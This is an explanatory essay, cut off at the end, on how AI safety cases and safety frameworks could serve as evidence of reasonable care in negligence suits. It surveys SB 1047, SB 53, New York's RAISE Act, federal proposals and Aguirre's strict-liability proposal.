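# Safety cases as evidence of reasonable care in liability proposals for frontier AI

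## What a safety case is and how courts decide whether a developer was careless

A safety case sets out, step by step and with evidence, why people can use a particular system in a stated way without unacceptable risk. In the nuclear, petrochemical and rail industries, operators write safety cases, which a regulator must approve before granting a license. Interest in writing them for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, grew quickly in 2024. Around the same time, several authors and lawmakers proposed that courts give weight to safety cases or similar safety documents in lawsuits over harm caused by an AI model. In such a lawsuit, a judge or jury must decide whether the developer took reasonable care, meaning the level of precaution the law expects of a sensible person or firm in the same position.

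Few texts on AI connect safety cases, which come from engineering, with the law of carelessness, which judges developed. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) makes only one suggestion about liability, that a regulator could use a safety case to judge, after the fact, whether a developer was negligent in deploying a model. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains how negligence law applies to frontier developers but does not mention safety cases, even though the two papers share an author and appeared five months apart.

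### The four parts of a safety case

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence, and sketch what each might look like for a frontier model.

The scope defines what the argument covers. The model in the sketch is a neural network with one trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Its developer trained it on web text using 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, then tuned it with human feedback to be helpful, harmless and honest. Anyone with a free online account can use it, and an AI assistant monitors activity and flags suspected misuse to staff. The scope allows for a year of expected gains from better prompting and added software tools, and for a certain amount of further training. The developer has to write a new case if the model goes beyond those limits.

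The objectives define "safe enough". In the sketch, risk is unacceptable if the model has at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people.

The arguments connect the evidence to the objectives. In the sketch, the developer makes an inability argument, which is that the model lacks the capability to cause serious harm even if it tries. The developer breaks this claim into red lines, each a dangerous capability, and argues that the model crosses none of them. For more capable models, a developer might argue that safeguards would stop the model from causing harm, that the model reliably behaves well, or that other AI systems have checked it.

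The sketch lists five pieces of evidence: a report on how the developer identified the risks, expert advice on where to set the red lines, the capability tests and the scripts that ran them, a report from outside testers who tried to provoke dangerous behavior, and a forecast of how far later improvements could raise the model's abilities.

A reviewer starts by assuming that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to persuade the reviewer otherwise. To do this, the developer must explain why its test results, taken together, mean that the risk is acceptable. Good test results without that explanation would not be enough, nor would a checklist of best practices.

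Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch as an illustration and do not claim that a case built this way would be sound. Its obvious gap is that none of the listed evidence could directly measure a one in ten million chance of disaster. Buhl and colleagues expect early safety cases to use vaguer objectives, or proxies such as capability thresholds. They also expect inability arguments to stop working as models improve, which has begun to happen for biological threats. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that in June 2026 OpenAI reported a model able to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The developer of such a model has to argue that its safeguards work, and in 2024 there were no well-established methods for supporting that argument.

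### Safety frameworks and model reports

A safety framework is a developer's company-wide plan for assessing and reducing risks from all its frontier models. Several bills call it a "safety and security protocol". By 2024, sixteen companies had promised to publish one, and four had done so when Buhl and colleagues wrote. Ramakrishnan lists laws in California and New York that have since made frameworks mandatory for frontier developers.

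A safety case must do more than show that the developer followed its framework. Suppose the framework allows release of any model that scores below a certain level on a test of biological weapons knowledge. The safety case would have to explain why a model that scores below that level is safe enough to release in the way the developer intends.

Developers also publish reports on individual models, often called "system cards", that give test results and describe safeguards. Buhl and colleagues think system cards arguably already make inability arguments. But the argument is usually implicit, and a report can consist of scores and descriptions with no argument.

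These documents prove different things in court. A framework is mainly evidence of what a company committed to do, and a model report is evidence of what it tested and found. A safety case records why the developer thought the risk was acceptable when it released the model, which is close to what a jury has to decide in a negligence suit. But *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that many AI labs disclose too little about their testing and safety measures for outsiders to verify their safety claims or assign liability after harm occurs.

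### The elements of negligence

Tort law lets injured people sue whoever wrongfully caused their injury. In the United States, each state has its own version, made mostly by judges. According to Ramakrishnan, negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. The injured person, called the plaintiff, must prove duty, breach, causation and harm.

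Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a company that releases a powerful model without carefully testing how people might misuse it and without reasonably effective safeguards. Within months, a criminal uses the model to write a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage.

Duty is easy to establish here because everyone owes a general duty to take care not to injure other people or their property. It would be harder to establish if the loss were purely financial or emotional. Ramakrishnan gives the example of an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer because its developer was negligent, and concludes that the customer would have no remedy under existing negligence doctrine.

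Breach is the failure to take reasonable care, which in the worm example was the skipped testing and missing safeguards. A safety case is most directly relevant to this element.

To prove causation, the owners of the damaged machines must show that the criminal could not have built or used the worm without the model, or could not have done so if the model had had decent safeguards. Even then, the developer may escape liability if the misuse was unforeseeable, because courts tend to treat unforeseeable misuse by a third party as breaking the chain of causation. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that AI companies acknowledge the danger of misuse, which makes it hard for them to call it unforeseeable. A safety case with a chapter on cyberattacks is such an acknowledgment, so it can weaken the developer's defense on causation even while it helps the developer argue that it did not breach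 its duty of care.

Harm, the last element, is the damage to the machines.

Courts have begun to hear negligence claims against AI developers. Fathom, a group that promotes its own scheme for governing AI, describes *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a mother alleged that her son's dependence on a role-playing chatbot led to his suicide. The court let the negligence claim proceed because she alleged that the chatbot's developers knew of the risks when they released it. According to Ramakrishnan, the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the developers had taken reasonable care.

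### The Hand formula

A well-known way to think about breach comes from Judge Learned Hand's opinion for the Second Circuit in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). In January 1944, a barge called the *Anna C* broke loose from a Manhattan pier and drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge. It sank with a cargo of flour. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak because the attendant had gone ashore 21 hours earlier. The court had to decide whether the barge's owner had been careless in leaving it unattended.

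Hand wrote that the answer depended on three variables: the probability *P* that the barge would break away, the gravity *L* of the injury if she did, and the burden *B* of adequate precautions. Omitting a precaution is careless if

*B* < *P* × *L*.

The harbor was crowded, wartime crews were constantly moving barges, and keeping an attendant aboard during working hours cost little. The court found the barge's owner at fault and made it bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

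The formula fits the objective in the frontier AI sketch well. If an event kills 1,000 people and each life is valued, for illustration, at $10 million, *L* is $10 billion. If *P* is one in ten million per year, *P* × *L* is $1,000 a year, and a developer would not be careless for omitting a precaution that costs more than that. But if the real probability is one in ten thousand, *P* × *L* is $1 million a year, and the developer would have to take many more precautions. (If a precaution removes only part of the risk, its cost is compared with that part alone.) The result therefore depends heavily on whether the developer's estimate of *P* was reasonable given what it knew, and the evidence is weakest on that question.

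A safety case may also leave out half of the comparison by showing that the remaining risk falls below a threshold without discussing *B*, the cost of reducing the risk further. A developer that skipped a cheap and effective safeguard might then have a satisfactory safety case and still be negligent. Some other industries deal with this by setting a middle band of risk. Buhl and colleagues explain that activities in this band are allowed, but operators must adopt every reasonable measure to reduce the risk. A safety case written to that standard would come closer to the legal test.

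Courts rarely have numbers to put into the formula. Hand offered the algebra only as a possible way to clarify the idea, and said that no general rule could settle when a barge needs an attendant.

### Industry custom and compliance with rules

A developer accused of carelessness will often reply that it did what everyone else in the industry does. The classic case rejecting that defense is the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), another of Hand's opinions. In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale came up and two of the barges sank off New Jersey. Radio forecasts had warned of worsening weather, and masters of other tows who had received a forecast took shelter. The masters of these two tugs had only their own private radios, and neither worked. Only one towing company supplied radios to its tugs, but the court still held the two tugs liable.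 Hand wrote that an entire industry may be too slow to adopt a new device, and that "Courts must in the end say what is required".

*An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) describes the custom in the case as going without radios. But Hand found no custom, because some tugs had radios and others did not. His remark that some omissions are inexcusable even if the whole industry makes them went further than the case required. The narrower finding, that practice was mixed, may be more relevant to AI. If one developer runs a test for dangerous capabilities and its competitors skip it, a plaintiff can cite that test to argue that the competitors were careless. A safety case that matches common practice is useful evidence for a developer, but a court can still find the common practice careless.

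Courts give more weight to breaking a government safety rule than to following one. Breaking a rule can establish carelessness more or less automatically, under a doctrine called negligence per se. The *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010), an influential summary of American tort law, applies the doctrine when someone violates a statute without excuse, the statute is meant to prevent that type of accident, and the victim belongs to the group it is meant to protect. Following a rule is only evidence of reasonable care, because courts treat such rules as a minimum, as *Regulatory Standards and Products Liability*, a law review article, explains. For example, a driver who keeps to the speed limit in thick fog can still be negligent.

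Voluntary standards and internal policies carry less weight, whether or not a developer follows them. In their survey of technology cases, Hurwitz and Lu find that compliance with a standard is almost never conclusive and that noncompliance alone is rarely enough to prove negligence. They looked at a fairly small set of reported decisions and disclose that ChatGPT helped with the research and drafting. They expect AI standards to carry even less weight, at least at first, because courts respect custom for the long experience behind it, and the AI industry has little. A company's own policy can help its defense, but departing from that policy in a way that raises the risk is evidence of negligence. Courts would probably treat a safety case that no statute requires in the same way.

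### Liability that does not depend on carelessness

Strict liability makes a defendant pay for harm it caused, however careful it was. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*, a newsletter essay, gives the example of a neighbor whose dog slips through a fence and damages a car. The neighbor pays, no matter how well he built the fence. Courts also apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas. van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier AI development could conceivably qualify, though courts are reluctant to add to the list. A safety case would not defeat a strict liability claim by showing that the developer took care. It might still help the developer argue that its activity is not abnormally dangerous, because one factor courts consider is how far reasonable care can reduce the risks.

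Product liability applies to makers and sellers of defective products. It mixes strict rules with rules close to negligence, and the mix varies by state. It focuses more on the product than on the maker's conduct, which can affect whether a jury sees safety documents at all. Hurwitz and Lu report that in strict product liability claims over a design, some courts admit evidence that the maker complied with standards, while others exclude it because the maker's care is irrelevant to such claims. Whether software counts as a product is still unsettled in most states. Even if it does, Ramakrishnan notes, product liability would not cover harm from a stolen model or one that a company uses only internally.

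### How much legal weight a document can have

Legislatures can change these defaults and give a safety document anything from a modest role in the trial to the power to end it.

| Legal effect | What the document does for the developer | What the injured person can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Admissible evidence | The judge or jury may weigh it along with everything else | Criticize it, or outweigh it with other evidence |
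| Rebuttable presumption | The court must presume that the developer took reasonable care | Win by disproving the presumption |
| Affirmative defense | The developer defeats or reduces the claim by proving that it met set conditions | Dispute that it met the conditions |
| Full immunity | The court dismisses the claim | Nothing, for claims the immunity covers |

Admissible evidence is the legal default, which a legislature can change. Some states have presumptions for products that meet government standards, and Hurwitz and Lu cite Michigan and Texas. Plaintiffs can sometimes overcome these presumptions, as they did in a 2021 Texas case against Toyota. The affirmative defense closely resembles the regulatory compliance defense. *Tort Law in the Age of Statutes* (Geistfeld 2014) lists that defense, negligence per se, and preemption as three doctrines that connect regulation to tort law. Preemption,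 under which federal law displaces state claims altogether, can work much like immunity, and it already blocks certain suits over medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration has approved. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields online platforms from liability for content they host, is broader still because it applies whether or not a platform meets safety standards.

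People often call a rule a "safe harbor" if it protects a defendant that meets stated conditions, whether through a presumption, a defense or immunity. Any such rule shifts much of the power to decide the case from the jury to whoever judges whether the developer has met the conditions, which for a safety case means judging whether its argument is good enough.

Proposals for frontier AI differ in how safety documents should affect a developer's liability, and they fall into four groups. Some authors and lawmakers, including the sponsors of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have courts weigh the documents as one piece of evidence among others. A second group would give a presumption, a defense or immunity to developers whose documents meet a set standard. A third wants safety records mainly for injured people, who need them to prove what a developer knew and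 did. A fourth would make developers pay for the harm their models cause, regardless of what is in their documents.

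## The view that courts should weigh safety documents as one piece of evidence

Under this view, a developer facing a lawsuit shows the court its safety documents, the other side challenges them, and the judge or jury decides how much they prove. The quality of the documents helps or hurts the developer's case but does not settle whether the developer took reasonable care.

Courts already admit most safety documents, so the main purpose of the proposals in this group is to make sure developers write them and to specify which features courts should look at.

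### Why the documents should count but not decide the case

Negligence depends on what a developer knew and did before the harm. By trial, everyone knows how the model failed, and the precaution that would have prevented it looks obvious. A document written before release shows which dangers the developer considered, which tests it ran and why it thought the results were good enough. Without one, the court has to rely on employees' memories and expert witnesses. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that independent experts may be scarce because many of the field's leading researchers have close professional and social ties to the companies.

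The main reason not to let the document decide the case is that the defendant wrote it. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry about something like the "winner's curse", in which the winning bidder in an auction tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value. In AI, the companies keenest to release their models may be the ones that most underestimate the danger. Such a company could write a sincere, well-organized safety case that was wrong, and if courts treated it as decisive, the company could escape liability because of its own overconfidence.

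Review before release would catch only some of these errors. Buhl and colleagues concede that reviewing a safety case takes subjective judgment and that inadequate ones might sometimes pass. If courts treat a safety case as only one piece of evidence, the plaintiff can rebut it with internal emails, new tests or a competitor's safer practice.

If meeting a fixed standard gave a developer complete protection, it would have less reason to do more than the standard required. Van der Merwe and colleagues fear that safety practices would then stop improving while the field is still young. Under an evidence rule, each further precaution still makes the developer's case a little stronger.

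The drawback of this view is that a developer cannot know in advance how much weight its safety document will carry, and two juries could weigh the same document differently. Court decisions would reduce this uncertainty slowly, since lawsuits often take years and most end in a settlement. Defenders of the view can reply that other industries live with the same uncertainty, and that a fixed rule is only as good as the practices it locks in. That reply is strong while developers are still working out how to test and safeguard their models, but it will weaken if they settle on methods that work.

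### Two suggestions from 2024

Buhl and colleagues suggest, in only two sentences, that regulators could use safety cases to judge negligence in retrospect. They present liability, like licensing, as a means of enforcement that regulators could combine with safety cases.

If liability were the means of enforcement, a developer could release a model without permission, and the regulator would examine the safety case if something went wrong. Buhl and colleagues do not discuss how a judge or jury should use the document or how much weight to give it. But the scope of a safety case would help anyone judging a release after the fact. A developer that let its model improve beyond the limits in the scope and kept relying on the old case would find it hard to argue that it had been careful.

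Van der Merwe and colleagues, writing in May 2024, are concerned that negligence law may discourage developers from investigating and recording risks. They suggest that a legislature could require developers to investigate and document the risks, specify that doing so is evidence that they were not negligent, or replace negligence with strict liability for certain risks.

The second remedy is the evidence proposal, which they do not develop further. As worded, it would reward a developer for investigating and documenting, without mentioning how well the developer did either. Suppose a developer carefully records that its model can help people make a nerve agent, then releases it without safeguards. Under the statute, the record would be evidence of care, but it would also prove that the developer knew of the danger. This would be a bad rule if the record created immunity, but it is acceptable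 because a court could still give more weight to the developer's knowledge.

Van der Merwe and colleagues also suggest that statutes could spell out particular duties for frontier developers, such as testing models for misuse, installing reasonably effective safeguards, and adequately discussing the risks before major decisions. A safety case would be natural evidence of whether a developer had met the last of these duties, since it is meant to inform decisions such as whether to release a model.

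### How SB 1047 came to treat safety documents as evidence

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced California's SB 1047 in 2024, and the legal effect of its safety documents changed over several versions of the bill. The bill addressed "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

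Early versions of SB 1047 included a "positive safety determination". According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for an April hearing, a developer had to decide before training a model whether it could reasonably rule out the model having, or coming close to having, a hazardous capability. It had to leave a safety margin and account for later modifications to the model. It then had to certify its conclusion under penalty of perjury and send it, with its reasons, to a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division.

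This was an inability argument in legal form, and it was the closest the bill came to requiring a safety case. A developer that could make the determination was exempt from many of the bill's other duties, including the duty to write a safety and security protocol. If the determination was an honest mistake, the developer still counted as compliant, provided it reported the error within 30 days of completing the training and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements. This protection did not cover unreasonable determinations.

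The difficulty was that a developer had to rule out dangerous capabilities in a model that did not yet exist, although it could test again after training. A later draft, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), turned the determination into a "limited duty exemption" that developers could choose to claim. In June, a committee of the Assembly, the legislature's lower house, removed the exemption. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes the replacement, which would require every developer of a covered model to write a protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

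In a July 23 letter to the Assembly's appropriations committee, the AI developer Anthropic (2024) proposed treating the protocol as evidence. It opposed letting the state penalize companies for weak protocols before any harm had occurred, because nobody yet knew which practices worked. Instead, companies would decide for themselves what to put in their protocols, and if a catastrophe followed, the quality of the protocol would be "a factor" in deciding whether the company had exercised reasonable care. Anthropic described the protocols as public records of what companies believe is a reasonable standard of care. It had an interest in this approach because it already had a similar policy.

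In August, Wiener accepted much of this. Calvin explains the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill. The amendments replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout and listed factors for judging it. They also dropped the proposed Frontier Model Division, removed the penalty of perjury, and limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

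The change from assurance to care mattered more than the similar wording suggests. Assurance, like a safety case, is about an outcome, whether there are good grounds for believing that the model is safe enough, while reasonable care is about the developer's conduct. A developer could take every sensible precaution and still be unable to assure anyone that a poorly understood model was safe. Under the August version, that developer would not have breached its duty of care in designing its protocol and safeguards. Calvin similarly explains the change by saying that models can behave unexpectedly and developers cannot foresee every harm.

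Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom in a second letter, on August 21, that the bill's benefits now likely outweighed its costs, though it was not certain of this. It listed as one benefit that the bill tied a company's liability to the quality of its protocol.

### What developers would have had to write down

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, using computing power that cost over $100 million. It also covered some expensive modifications of those models. The bill would have required developers to produce four kinds of document.

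The first was the safety and security protocol, which the developer had to write before training began. It had to specify protections that would satisfy the duty of reasonable care if they worked, identify a testing procedure, and describe when the developer would shut the model down. Its requirements had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed them. The developer had to publish the protocol, with redactions to protect interests such as trade secrets and public safety, and show the full version to the Attorney General on request.

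The second was a record of tests. Before releasing a model, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm. It then had to record the tests and results, so far as reasonably possible, in enough detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure. It had to keep the record for as long as the model was available and for five years afterward.

Anthropic had objected in July to the demand for completely precise and reproducible tests. It said that its methods were changing quickly and that a developer could not list every test before a training run lasting several months. The August amendments dealt with the second complaint by requiring the record before release instead of before training. They kept the replicability standard, which would have been valuable in court because an expert for the state could have repeated the developer's test,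 changed one assumption and shown how the result changed. However, the expert would have needed access to the model, and the bill did not require developers to preserve old models.

The third was an annual statement of compliance, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. It had to assess the critical harms the model might cause and the risk that following the protocol would not be enough to prevent them. The fourth, required from 2026, was an outside auditor's report on whether the developer had met the bill's requirements.

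None of these was a safety case in the strict sense. The protocol was a safety framework that the developer wrote before training, so it could not explain what the finished model's test results meant. The test record contained evidence but no argument. The compliance statement included a risk assessment, but the developer did not have to show that the remaining risk was acceptable. A developer could have met all these requirements without connecting the documents in a single argument that the model was safe enough to release.

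### The four considerations in section 22606(b)

The bill told courts how to use this material in section 22606(b). It listed four considerations that were "relevant but not conclusive" in deciding whether a developer had exercised the reasonable care that the bill required:

1. how good the developer's protocol was;
2. how faithfully the developer carried it out;
3. how the protocol compared, on paper and in practice, with those of developers of similarly powerful models;
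4. how well and how rigorously the developer investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risks of critical harm.

The first three concern the protocol. A safety case would have fallen under the fourth, because arguing that a particular model was safe enough is part of investigating and evaluating its risks.

A hypothetical case shows how the considerations might have worked. A developer called Larkfield spends $150 million on computing power to train a covered model. In its protocol, Larkfield promises two checks before release. The first measures how often the model can break into simulated power station control software, and Larkfield will not release a model that succeeds more than 20 percent of the time. The second is two weeks of attacks by outside testers. The model succeeds 17 percent of the time on the first check, but Larkfield cuts the outside testing to four days to meet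 its launch date. Six months later, criminals connect the model to hacking tools, follow its precise instructions and black out a region, causing $900 million in damage. The Attorney General sues.

The quality of the protocol mostly favors the state. Larkfield can point to a clear limit that anyone can check, but the protocol does not explain why 20 percent is safe. It also has only one sentence on what might happen if users connect the model to other software, although the bill required a detailed account of how the testing dealt with such modifications.

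Larkfield was faithful to its plan in respecting the 20 percent limit, but it broke its promise about outside testing. The state can prove this by comparing the protocol with the testers' schedule. Larkfield may reply that another ten days would not have revealed the problem. That argument might help it on causation, but the company still departed from its own plan to save time.

Suppose Larkfield has three competitors with similarly powerful models and limits close to 20 percent, and two of them run the test with hacking tools connected. Larkfield's protocol, which leaves the tools out, is then comparable to theirs in most respects but worse in the one that matters. If none of the three used tools, the comparison would help Larkfield, but the court could still find the whole group careless, as in *The T.J. Hooper*.

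The last consideration can count for or against Larkfield. The company kept complete records of its tests, including a memo in which an engineer warned that hacking tools might raise the success rate, and a reply from management ordering automatic monitoring of suspicious accounts. The exchange is evidence that Larkfield looked for risks and responded to them, but also that it knew about this risk and released the model without measuring it. The state's expert then repeats the recorded test with hacking tools connected, and the model succeeds 45 percent of the time.

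Larkfield would probably lose, but the bill gave no formula for weighing the considerations. Suppose instead that Larkfield had tested with tools, measured 19 percent, explained why that was acceptable and completed the two weeks of outside testing. All four considerations would favor it. The state could still win by showing that a cheap filter would have blocked the instructions the criminals used. None of them covers the cost of a precaution, which is the *B* in the Hand formula. A court could consider that cost only because the list was not conclusive.

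### Who could have sued, and why the bill failed

Only the Attorney General could have sued for the violation in the Larkfield example. For a first violation that caused harm, the state could have sought a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, which for Larkfield is $15 million. It could also have sought damages, including punitive damages, and a court order to stop the violation.

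The bill gave people injured by a model no new right to sue, though it left their existing rights intact. The blacked-out region's hospitals and factories could have brought ordinary negligence claims and used Larkfield's published protocol and audit report as evidence. But section 22606(b) applied to the bill's own duty of care, so it would not have determined what a judge had to consider in a private suit. An early version came closer because, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, it tasked the Frontier Model Division with drafting model jury instructions for suits by individuals injured by a model's hazardous capability. That task was dropped when the division was removed from the bill.

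thezvi, in *Guide to SB 1047*, a newsletter post that goes through the amended bill clause by clause, argues that the bill would have changed less in court than its critics feared. A developer whose carelessness led to a catastrophe would face ruinous lawsuits under existing law too. After a disaster, the main differences would be that the court had a protocol and a risk assessment to examine, and that the Attorney General clearly had standing to sue. This seems right for a large company that already keeps good records. For a company that would otherwise have written little down, the new evidence could have decided the case.

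There were also critics who thought the bill demanded too little, among them the law professor Gabriel Weil, who favors strict liability.

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, for reasons that had little to do with how courts should use safety documents. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, without regard to whether they were used in high-risk settings. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous and that the bill might give the public a false sense of security. He agreed that developers must adopt safety protocols. The veto left the "relevant but not conclusive" approach untried, and no court has applied the four considerations.

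### Whether existing commitments already set the standard

Kierans and colleagues argue that safety documents can carry legal force without a statute like SB 1047, because courts already consider voluntary standards. In 2023, leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, has published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Kierans and colleagues conclude that these texts already help define the care developers owe, especially when the companies themselves have warned of catastrophe.

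Kierans and colleagues take their main example from NIST's guidance on generative AI, which suggests that developers make a plan for halting the development or deployment of a system that poses unacceptable risk. They report that many frontier developers appeared to have no such plan, and infer that those companies may already be in breach of their duty of care. They also recommend that developers write a safety case for each major release, covering any unexpected capabilities discovered during training.

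The general point is sound, because a company that announces a precaution and then skips it has given a plaintiff useful evidence. But the example is weaker than they suggest. By their own account, the White House commitment named the NIST framework as one example of a forum or mechanism for developing shared standards, which falls short of a promise to follow everything in it. NIST also tells users to apply the framework as best suits their needs. Even a clear failure to comply with a standard rarely proves negligence on its own, as Hurwitz and Lu found, and a plaintiff would still have to show that a plan for halting development would have prevented the injury.

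Existing commitments probably influence what a court would regard as reasonable, but a developer can argue that a commitment was vague, that it applied to a different kind of model, or that no competitor read it the same way. Statutes that require developers to publish and follow a framework remove some of these arguments.

### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California enacted such a statute a year after the veto, when Newsom signed Wiener's SB 53 in September 2025. It requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must explain how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. When these companies release a new frontier model, they must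 also publish a summary of their assessment of those risks. They must report serious safety incidents to the state.

SB 53 dropped the parts of SB 1047 that dealt most directly with carelessness, namely the general duty to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm and the list of considerations for judging whether a developer did so. Only the Attorney General can seek SB 53's civil penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation.

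An injured person cannot sue a developer simply for breaking SB 53's publication rules. They can still sue for negligence and offer the published framework and model report as evidence, under the ordinary rules of evidence. If the developer departed from its framework, the plaintiff could also try to argue that the violation was negligence per se, which in California creates a rebuttable presumption of negligence. The developer would answer that SB 53 is a transparency law and does not set a standard of care.

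New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, with agreed amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. Like SB 53, it requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks, and it gives them 72 hours to report serious incidents. The state can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 stated that it created no private right of action. Such a clause stops people from suing over a violation alone and gives the developer an argument against treating a violation as automatic proof of carelessness. But it does not make a published framework inadmissible in a negligence suit.

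Illinois enacted a frontier AI law, SB 315, in July 2026. Another Illinois bill, SB 3444, would instead protect developers from liability if they met certain conditions.

The California and New York laws give a plaintiff more information than was available in 2024, but little guidance on what it proves. Neither law lists the quality of a developer's framework, or how it compares with competitors' frameworks, as factors for a jury to consider. Lawyers would have to make those comparisons themselves, mostly from redacted documents.

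### Federal proposals in 2026

Congress has discussed a nationwide duty of care. Rozen (2026) reported on September 11, 2026, in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, that senators were debating a bill that would require AI companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Under the bill, the government could block the release of certain models, and federal courts would be involved if it tried. The negotiators were John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat.

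A few days later, Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) added that the commerce secretary might get the power to request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. A safety case would be an obvious form of proof. This arrangement resembles the regulatory use that Buhl and colleagues describe, in that the developer would explain itself to a government department. According to 凤凰网's *美参议院酝酿AI监管立法* (2026), a Chinese account of the Reuters story, the secretary could also send government examiners to test products. Reuters could not immediately establish what would count as "reasonable".

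These reports describe what developers would have to show the government. They do not mention any rule on how much weight a court would give the same evidence if an injured person sued. If a department accepted a developer's evidence, that might help the developer at trial, and a rejection would help the plaintiff.

Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported on September 14 that the draft would also override state AI laws, but that the negotiators had published no text. If the provision displaced only statutes such as SB 53, plaintiffs could still sue for negligence but might lose some of the documents that those statutes make public. If it also displaced state negligence claims, there would be no private suit in which to use the documents.

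President Trump suggested that the government's existing powers were sufficient, which implied that he would not sign a bill creating new rules. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by September 29 and that the senators might not introduce a bill before the November election.

Democrats in both chambers then proposed their own plans. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House Democrat's draft bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue the developers for damages. On the same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a separate framework for catastrophic risks.

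## The view that good safety documents should earn legal protection

When safety documents are only evidence, a developer learns whether they were good enough only when a court rules on them, perhaps years after the model's release. Supporters of safe harbors want developers to know sooner. A company that met stated conditions would get a presumption, a defense or immunity, and could count on it when deciding what to test and how much insurance to buy. Legislatures could also offer the protection to attract companies to a voluntary safety scheme. Some supporters go further and argue that developers should not normally be liable for what other people do with their models.

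Most of these proposals rely on a safety framework or a certificate. Only one gives the central role to safety cases.

### A safety case as the way out of strict liability

In *Close the Gates*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2024) proposes strict liability for AI systems that are highly autonomous, handle a very wide range of tasks and perform at the level of human experts. Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology. He would treat building or running such a system as an abnormally dangerous activity. All the companies responsible for it would be liable for any harm and would have to divide the cost among themselves. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or willful misconduct.

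A developer could avoid strict liability by showing that it used little computing power, meaning at most a tenth of the caps Aguirre wants governments to impose (10<sup>27</sup> operations for training). It could also do so by showing that the system is weak, narrow or passive, or that it is guaranteed to be safe, secure and controllable. A passive system can hardly act without a person directing it. Credible estimates would be enough to show low computing power. To show any of the other things, the developer would have to write a safety case and persuade a government agency, or an auditor with agency credentials, to approve it.

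Approval would return the developer to the ordinary liability rules, which is less protection than the term "safe harbor" suggests. In the United States, an injured person could still sue for negligence, and the safety case would be one piece of evidence among others, as in SB 1047.

Showing that a system is weak, narrow or passive is a kind of inability argument, and it would usually be easier than showing that a powerful system is safe. Aguirre defines a guarantee as a numerical probability for some event, together with a reason to believe the number. The same requirement makes the one in ten million objective in Buhl and colleagues' sketch hard to meet. In practice, the scheme would mostly push companies toward less dangerous types of system. Aguirre intends this, and hopes companies will not build the most dangerous type until they can make it trustworthy.

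A system can change type after approval, for example when a customer connects a passive model to software tools and turns it into an agent. Aguirre's definition partly addresses this by requiring a passive system to remain limited even after modest modification, but someone would still have to decide which modifications are modest. Aguirre wants companies, nonprofits and government agencies to develop standards for such terms. The standards would also cover how developers should write safety cases, how regulators should grant safe harbors, and how courts should treat a developer that never claimed one. Until those standards existed, a developer could not easily predict whether an agency would approve its case, so the safe harbor would provide little certainty.

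Aguirre added the liability scheme after first posting the paper in November 2023. A version dated September 2024 relied mainly on limits on computing power, and the call for standards on safety cases comes from the March 2025 revision. That revision mentions that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was rescinded, which happened in January 2025, and that the industry opposed SB 1047. It therefore came after California's first round of liability proposals and did not inspire them.

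### Ball's case for relief from misuse claims

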